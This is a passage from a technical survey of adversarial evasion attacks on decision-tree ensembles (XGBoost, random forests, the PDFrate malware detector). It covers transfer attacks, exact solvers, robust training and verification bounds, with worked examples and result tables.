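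That is far higher than the 48.6% on digits, but the task was much easier. XGBoost was more than 99% accurate on both collections, and any two models that are right 99% of the time must agree at least 98% of the time. The network could have reached that level of agreement by learning to recognise attacks, without learning anything specific to XGBoost.

Nassiri and colleagues ran a 50-step PGD attack on the surrogate and compared it with random noise under the same ε, measured in standard deviations. They counted only records that the target had classified correctly. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack changed XGBoost's answer up to 38.5 percentage points more often than noise did, at ε = 0.30. On N-BaIoT, the largest gap was 52 points, at ε = 0.10.

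Comparing the attack with uniform noise makes it look better, but this can't account for the result on N-BaIoT. Since the gap was 52 points at ε = 0.10, the attack must have changed XGBoost's answer on at least 52% of records. Uniform noise at ε = 0.50 did so on only 26.1%, although its average change of 0.25 per feature is more than double the largest change available to the attack. Nassiri and colleagues cut off values outside the range in the data, which would halve the average for a feature already at the edge of its range, but the resulting 0.125 is still above the attack's limit of 0.10. The surrogate's gradient therefore helped the attack find changes that fooled XGBoost, and this is some of the best evidence that attacks can transfer from a neural network to boosted trees.

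A surrogate trained to imitate the target would not have helped in Zaro's experiment, because hardly any permitted change could fool XGBoost. But Zaro prevented the attack from changing about half of the features. Nassiri and colleagues let it change every feature and did not check whether the altered records could correspond to real traffic.

It is also unclear how much the imitation helped. Nassiri and colleagues did not compare their surrogate with one trained on correct labels, a comparison that would show what an attacker gains from querying the target. Neither did Alevcan and colleagues, who trained their surrogate on a forest's predictions about malware.

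### A random forest in public use

The best-documented attack on a deployed tree ensemble targeted PDFrate, a public website that checks PDF documents for malware. PDFrate uses a random forest of 1,000 trees and 202 features, and reports the percentage of trees that vote "malicious". In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked it using a surrogate that was not a neural network and was built without PDFrate's answers.

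Šrndić and Laskov's surrogate was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which has a usable gradient. They trained it offline and contacted the website only to test the finished files. They knew 135 of the features and could influence 68. Their attack followed the surrogate's gradient while moving each document's features closer to those of real harmless documents. Unlike most attacks in this literature, it produced real files, and a separate analysis service confirmed that the malware in them still worked.

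The attack altered 100 malicious documents from the forest's own training data, 97 of which had originally scored 100%. Afterwards the median score was 29% when the surrogate had trained on the same documents as the forest, and about 34% when it had trained on documents collected elsewhere.

The second surrogate was a poor match for the forest. It classified only 61% of the forest's training documents correctly, and even before the attack it misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious documents as harmless. The attack using it still worked almost as well as the one using the better surrogate, which is direct evidence that a poor copy can produce changes that fool a forest.

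The surrogate may not explain much of the attack's success, however. A simpler attack, which copied the features of real harmless documents without using a gradient, lowered the median score to between 28% and 42%. Much of the success therefore probably came from making malicious documents resemble harmless ones. Šrndić and Laskov also tested random changes on a local copy of the forest, giving the most important features random values typical of harmless documents. This sharply reduced accuracy when they edited the lists of features directly, but had little effect in real files, where changing one feature often alters several others.

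A median of about 30% also means that hundreds of trees still voted "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou, who had developed PDFrate, repeated the attacks on it in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (2015). With each of the two surrogates, 99 of the 100 altered documents scored below 50%, so a simple majority vote would have classified them as benign. But only seven documents from the poorer surrogate and four from the better one scored 25% or less.

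Smutz and Stavrou therefore proposed a third answer, "uncertain", for any score between 25% and 75%. It would have flagged more than 90% of the altered documents for further checks. It would also have added many checks on ordinary documents, because this forest gave scores in that range to 18.9% of a set of 12,000, half of them malicious. A newer forest trained on over 100,000 documents did so for only 3.7% of the set.

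## How transferred attacks compare with attacks made for trees

A transfer experiment shows how often changes made for a neural network also fool a tree. It doesn't show how many other changes of the same size would have fooled the tree, or whether a much smaller change would have been enough. Attacks that use the tree's thresholds and leaves can determine both, sometimes exactly.

### The smallest change that works

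Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the attacker's problem as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here c(x) is the model's answer for the input x, and d is the size of the change, measured with the L∞, L1, L2 or L0 norm. The L0 norm counts the features that change.

They proved that even finding an input with the other answer, at any distance, is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into trees. The puzzle is to decide whether all the clauses in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", can hold at once. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs +1 if the clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it fails. With 13 clauses, one failure contributes −13 and the other trees add at most 12, so the total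 is positive only if every clause holds. An algorithm that could always find an input with a positive total, when one exists, could therefore solve the puzzle.

Ensembles trained on real data are often easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues translated the attack into a mixed-integer linear program, a form that standard optimisation software can solve. The program has four parts:

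- A yes/no variable for each comparison in the ensemble. If x₁ < 0.30 is true, then x₁ < 0.50 must be true as well.
- A variable for each leaf. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it must agree with the comparisons on its path.
- A condition that the values of the active leaves add up to the wrong answer.
- The distance to minimise. Between two neighbouring thresholds, the best value for a feature is the one closest to its original value, so the comparisons determine the distance.

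If the solver finishes, it has found the smallest change that works and proved that no smaller one exists. The solver can also enforce rules for valid records, for example that an applicant has exactly one type of housing.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that tell 2s from 6s in MNIST. Two were tree ensembles, one with 1,000 boosted trees and the other a forest of 80 trees. The others were two logistic regressions, a neural network, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a model that combines sets of linear classifiers. The logistic regressions had an error rate of 1.5%, and the other five models had 0.20% or 0.25%. On 100 test images that every model classified correctly, the tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four distance measures.

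The comparison may have made the neural network and the support vector machine look less fragile than they were. The exact method did not cover them, so Kantchelian and colleagues mostly attacked them with gradient descent, which can miss smaller changes. But the exact method did work on the logistic regressions and the combined linear classifiers, and the trees were more fragile than those too.

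### Searching leaf by leaf

The exact solver becomes slow on large ensembles. Zhang and colleagues built a faster attack on the fact that an ensemble's output depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree. They call this list of leaves a leaf tuple. Their attack starts from a misclassified input and changes one leaf at a time to bring it closer to the original:

1. Draw a random input that the ensemble misclassifies and move it towards the original as far as a simple search allows.
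2. List the leaf it reaches in each tree. Move to the point closest to the original in the box where these leaves overlap.
3. Find the trees whose thresholds stop the point from moving closer. Only a change of leaf in one of these trees can shorten the distance.
4. For each of these trees, list the other leaves whose boxes overlap with the current boxes of all the remaining trees. Each one gives a new leaf tuple that some real input can reach.
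5. Discard the tuples that restore the right answer, and move to the closest of the rest.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no single change of leaf helps, then try small random shifts to escape a dead end.

Suppose three one-split trees vote for class 1 when x₁ > 0.50, x₁ > 0.70 and x₂ > 0.60 respectively. The original input, (0.40, 0.40), belongs to class 0 and gets no votes for class 1, so an attacker needs two votes to change the answer. The search starts at (0.90, 0.90), where all three trees vote for class 1. The closest point to the input that keeps all three votes is just above (0.70, 0.60), at an L∞ distance of 0.30. Switching the second tree to its other leaf leaves two votes and allows x₁ to fall to just above 0.50, which reduces the distance to 0.20. Switching either of the remaining votes would restore the right answer, so the search stops.

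The smallest change that works here is 0.20, but the search doesn't find it from every starting point. From (0.90, 0.40), where the first two trees vote for class 1, the search stops at 0.30 because a smaller change would require two trees to change leaves. The real attack therefore tries 20 starting points and keeps the best result.

The table compares attacks on two ensembles that classify all ten MNIST digits. It lists the average L∞ norm of each attack's changes, where smaller is better for the attack.

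| Attack | What the attacker uses | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Thresholds and leaves | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | Thresholds and leaves | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| Cube | Scores | 0.056 | 0.017 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels only | 0.117 | – |
| SignOPT | Labels only | 0.195 | – |

On the boosted trees, the leaf-tuple attack's changes were 2.07 times as large as the smallest changes that would fool the model. On the forest, they were within about 11% of the smallest possible size. The attack took 0.237 seconds per image on the boosted trees, while the exact solver took 375 seconds and so ran on only 50 images instead of 500.

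The three query attacks did worse. Cube changes a few randomly chosen features by the maximum allowed and keeps the change if it lowers the model's score for the correct class. Its changes to the boosted trees' inputs were 4 times as large as the optimum. HopSkipJump and SignOPT start from a misclassified input and follow the decision boundary towards the original, using only the model's labels. Their changes were about 8 and 14 times as large as the optimum. A tree ensemble's boundary is made of flat faces and corners, so an attack may have to move away from the original before it can reach a better leaf, and one that checks only nearby points won't do this.

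A model can therefore look many times more robust than it is if the attack has no access to its thresholds. A high success rate does not solve this problem. In *Boundary on the Table*, a label-only attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against a single tree, a forest and XGBoost on land-cover data, but also more than 95% of the time against logistic regression and the pretrained model TabPFN. The smallest successful change could be used to rank the models, since the success rates are all too close to 100% to do so.

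### Transfer budgets and the minimum

The 2016 transfer experiment on digits used FGSM examples made for the network with a budget of ε = 0.25. That is about 28 times the average of 0.009 that an optimal attacker needed against the ten-digit forest.

The ratio is only a rough guide because the models differ. Papernot and colleagues attacked a single tree, while Zhang and colleagues attacked a forest of 400 trees with an accuracy of 90.7%. The task also matters a great deal. A forest that Zhang and colleagues trained only to tell 2 from 6 needed an average change of 0.121, about half the 2016 budget.

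The experiments of Demontis and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they also used two digits. Their smallest budget for transferred attacks, on a forest that distinguished 8 from 9, was an L2 norm of 1. Direct attacks on the forest for 2 and 6 needed an average of 0.194. If the two forests were similar, this smallest budget was about five times the average needed for a direct attack.

When the allowed change is much larger than the smallest change that fools a tree, a transferred attack can succeed without being well aimed. Random changes of the same size as the attack may still fail, since the changes that fool the tree may be only a tiny part of those allowed.

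### Attacking a smooth copy of the trees

*Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* reports results for both directed and random changes to inputs. Its attack follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the trees, which is in effect a surrogate model that uses the target's own thresholds.

Three adjustments make this practical. The smoothed model still has nearly flat regions, so at each step the attack can also slightly change one randomly chosen feature. Computing the full gradient means following every path through every tree, so a faster version samples one path per tree. Because tabular features have very different scales, the budget limits how far a value can move in rank within the training data. With ε = 0.2, it can move up or down by at most 20 percentiles.

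The table shows accuracy at that budget on two data sets, one for predicting whether a person has a high income and one for diagnosing breast cancer. GenAttack is a genetic search that queries the model.

| Data and model | Unaltered | Random changes | Smooth copy | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, forest | 77.6% | 43.7% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Income, XGBoost | 85.3% | 44.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
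| Breast cancer, forest | 95.4% | 89.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Breast cancer, XGBoost | 96.0% | 84.5% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

On the cancer data, random changes reduced the forest's accuracy only slightly, but adversarial changes within the same size limit made it misclassify almost every record. Random changes did much more damage on the income data. At ε = 0.8, they cut the forest's accuracy to 29.9%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The test may therefore have tried several random changes on each record, which would overstate the effect of noise.

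The study did not test examples made for a separately trained network, but its results give two reference points for judging such a transferred attack. If the examples left the cancer forest's accuracy near 90%, the network would have contributed almost nothing to the attack, while an accuracy near 10% would mean that the network guided the attack almost as well as the trees' own thresholds.

Even an attack computed on a copy of the target trees can fail on the trees themselves. On German credit records, the smooth-copy attack left XGBoost's accuracy at 42.3%, while GenAttack cut it to 25.4%. When the copy was smoothed too much on the same data, the attack found changes that fooled the copy but not the real trees. A separately trained network has no access to the trees' thresholds, so it is not surprising that its examples often fail to fool them.

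### Both kinds of attack on the same models

Zaro also attacked the four network-traffic detectors directly, at the same budget of ε = 0.5. SimBA, an attack that changes one feature at a time and keeps the change if the target's score falls, cut the convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7%. The rate under transferred PGD was 75.8%, so the transfer test missed most of the network's weakness.

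The trees withstood the direct attacks almost as well as the transferred ones. Under SimBA, the forest caught 99.8% of altered flows and XGBoost 99.3%. Because SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's range, it can miss a narrow box, as FGSM did in the worked example. Zaro therefore wrote a search that lists the trees' thresholds within the budget and tries values just below and just above them. Under this search, the forest caught 99.3% and XGBoost 99.2%, consistent with the exact solver's results.

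The transferred attacks therefore gave an accurate estimate of the trees' robustness but a badly misleading one of the convolutional network's, and only the direct attacks could show which estimate was accurate. Transferred attacks can also be misleading about trees, as they were on the phishing data.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

Knowing how to attack a tree also makes it possible to train a more robust one. Chen and colleagues changed the rule for choosing splits. Their method assumes that an attacker can move every training example by up to ε, and it scores each split after the most harmful moves. Only examples within ε of the threshold can affect the result, because the attacker can't move any others across it.

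For the ten borrowers in the earlier example, ordinary training chose the debt split, with a Gini score G of 0.17, over the income split, with 0.32. Now suppose that nobody's income is within ε of the threshold, but five people's debts are: two of the four repayers on the low-debt side, and three of the five defaulters on the high-debt side. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues save time by checking only four cases. Applied to the debt split, with the Gini score for simplicity, the cases are:

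| Moves by the five borrowers | Low-debt side | High-debt side | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 repay | 1 repays, 5 default | 0.167 |
| All end up on the high side | 2 repay | 3 repay, 5 default | 0.375 |
| All end up on the low side | 4 repay, 3 default | 1 repays, 2 default | 0.476 |
| All switch sides | 2 repay, 3 default | 3 repay, 2 default | 0.480 |

The debt split's worst score is 0.480, while the income split's score stays at 0.32, so the robust method chooses income. The four cases only approximate the worst case, because an attacker who moved both repayers up and only two of the defaulters down would leave an even mix on each side, with a score of 0.5. For single trees, Chen and colleagues use a slower method that looks for such moves by making each side's share of the two classes as equal as possible.

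For boosted trees that distinguish the digits 2 and 6, the rule raised the average smallest successful change from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy only fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. However, the robust trees were also deeper, with six levels instead of four. On a data set of RNA sequences, the average change rose less, from 0.034 to 0.054, and accuracy fell more, from 96.5% to 88.0%.

### Training on adversarial examples

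Another approach, which Kantchelian and colleagues call adversarial boosting, is to attack the ensemble during training and add the altered examples, with their correct labels, to the data for the next tree. In each of 1,000 rounds, they changed up to 28 pixels, by any amount, in each of the 11,876 training images. The final model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and of the models they compared, it was the hardest to fool by changing a few pixels. But it was easier to fool than the ordinary one with small changes measured by L1, L2 or L∞.

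Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training failed because the early trees never train on the examples that fool later versions of the ensemble, but remain in the final model. The choice of attack probably mattered more, because adversarial training helps mainly against the kind of change it uses. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained boosted trees on adversarial examples, but limited how much each pixel could change instead of how many pixels could change. On the same two digits, with changes of up to 0.3, this cut the error under the best possible attack from 89.6% to 15.1%. Their model also keeps its early trees, so those trees can't fully explain the earlier failure.

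Training a forest on examples transferred from a network may not protect it against direct attacks. The training examples would contain changes chosen using the network's gradient, which may not be the changes that the forest's own thresholds are most vulnerable to.

Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on phishing data after adding Square Attack examples equal to a quarter of the original training set. Clean accuracy fell by 0.001, but the model's score under the weaker ZOO attack fell from 0.977 to 0.928. They attribute the larger drop to the retrained model being smoother, which gives ZOO more information to guide its search.

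### Bounds that cover every attack

Andriushchenko and Hein instead trained trees to have a provable limit on their error. For boosted trees with one split each, they can compute the worst case exactly. Each tree tests a single feature, so they find the most damaging value of each feature separately and add up the results.

Deeper trees combine features, which makes the exact calculation hard again. They therefore calculate a bound by letting the attacker choose the worst reachable leaf in every tree independently:

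G̃(x, y) = Σₜ min over δ of y · fₜ(x + δ)

Here fₜ is the output of tree t, y is the correct label (+1 or −1), and δ is any change within the budget. If G̃ is positive, even this unrealistically strong attacker cannot change the answer.

In the earlier ensemble, the three trees gave +0.8, −0.3 and +0.4. If the correct label is +1 and the trees' worst reachable leaves are +0.3, −0.5 and +0.4, the total is 0.2, so the input is provably safe. If the first tree's worst leaf is −0.2 instead, the total is −0.3, and the input may or may not be safe, because it might be impossible to reach all the worst leaves at once. For example, one tree's worst leaf might require an income above 0.50 and another's an income below 0.45.

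Training that keeps this bound high also brings it close to the exact value. For the digits 2 and 6 at ε = 0.3, the bound on the ordinary model's error was 100%, about 10 points above the exact error. For Andriushchenko and Hein's robust model, the bound was 4.1% and the exact error was 3.8%. Trees trained with Chen and colleagues' split rule had an exact error of 6.9%.

A proved bound also settles the question of transfer within its budget. A transferred example is just one of the inputs in the box around the original, so for the same model, test images and budget,

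error under a transferred attack ≤ error under the best attack ≤ proved bound

On all ten MNIST digits, Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees had a clean error of 2.68% and a proved upper bound of 12.46% on their error under any attack with ε = 0.3. The bound covers FGSM attacks on those test images with ε = 0.25, whichever network the attacker uses, as well as random noise within the ε = 0.3 limit. In the 2016 experiment, by comparison, the ordinary tree misclassified 79.31% of the network's examples. The bound does not cover larger changes, such as turning a single black pixel white, or images other than the test images that Andriushchenko and Hein checked.

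A tree that classifies every transferred example correctly may still be fooled by other changes within the budget. In the worked example with the reversed weight, FGSM always missed a small change that would have fooled the tree. Testing more surrogates makes a hidden weakness less likely but cannot rule one out, because each surrogate supplies only a few of the changes that the budget allows.

### Checking robustness in practice

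Exact checks are still slow. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) trained eight kinds of tree ensemble on six data sets and checked them with Kantchelian and colleagues' method. Checking time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees, and boosted trees were usually quicker to check than forests. The table shows some of their results on payment-fraud data at a perturbation budget of about 0.00015.

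| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Forest with Chen and colleagues' rule | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Forest trained with Groot | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Boosted trees with Andriushchenko and Hein's method | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

Groot is a faster method that finds the best split under worst-case changes to the inputs. The forest trained with it was almost as robust as the boosted trees in the last row but took about a thousandth of the time to train. On census income data, by contrast, the attack lowered the ordinary forest's accuracy only from 85% to 84%, and hardening made almost no difference.

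The ordinary forest's collapse on fraud data is surprising because Gerlach and colleagues had chosen a budget at which an attack would succeed on only about a tenth of the inputs an ordinary forest classified correctly. However, they tuned the forest again before the final test. If many records lie at nearly the same tiny distance from a threshold, a slight difference between the forest used to set the budget and the retuned one could determine whether an attack succeeds on few of those records or on most.

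High accuracy under attack can also be misleading. A model that gives nearly every record the most common answer is very hard to fool but nearly useless for detecting fraud. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models behaved this way. They do not report how much fraud each model caught, so readers cannot tell from the accuracies in the table whether the hardened models did the same.

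Several recent methods make exact checks faster. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) restricts the solver to a small set of relevant features. On an MNIST forest, this cut the time for a batch of attacks from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes, but the restricted search missed an existing attack in 8.7% of cases. Rerunning the full search when the restricted one failed brought the total time to 27 minutes.

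*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) changes the model instead of the solver. It prunes an ensemble until thresholds on the same feature in different trees are far apart, so that a permitted change to one feature can affect only one tree. This removes the contradictions that weaken Andriushchenko and Hein's bound, and robustness can be checked in polynomial time instead of potentially exponential time. These ensembles lose a little accuracy but are usually more robust than ordinary ones. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted systems such as LightGBM.

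For tables where each altered field takes the attacker effort, *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) measures robustness as the smallest number of features that must change to alter a forest's decision. Its algorithm also lists every way to alter the decision with that many changes. A transfer experiment could use this list to check whether a network's gradient selects the same features.
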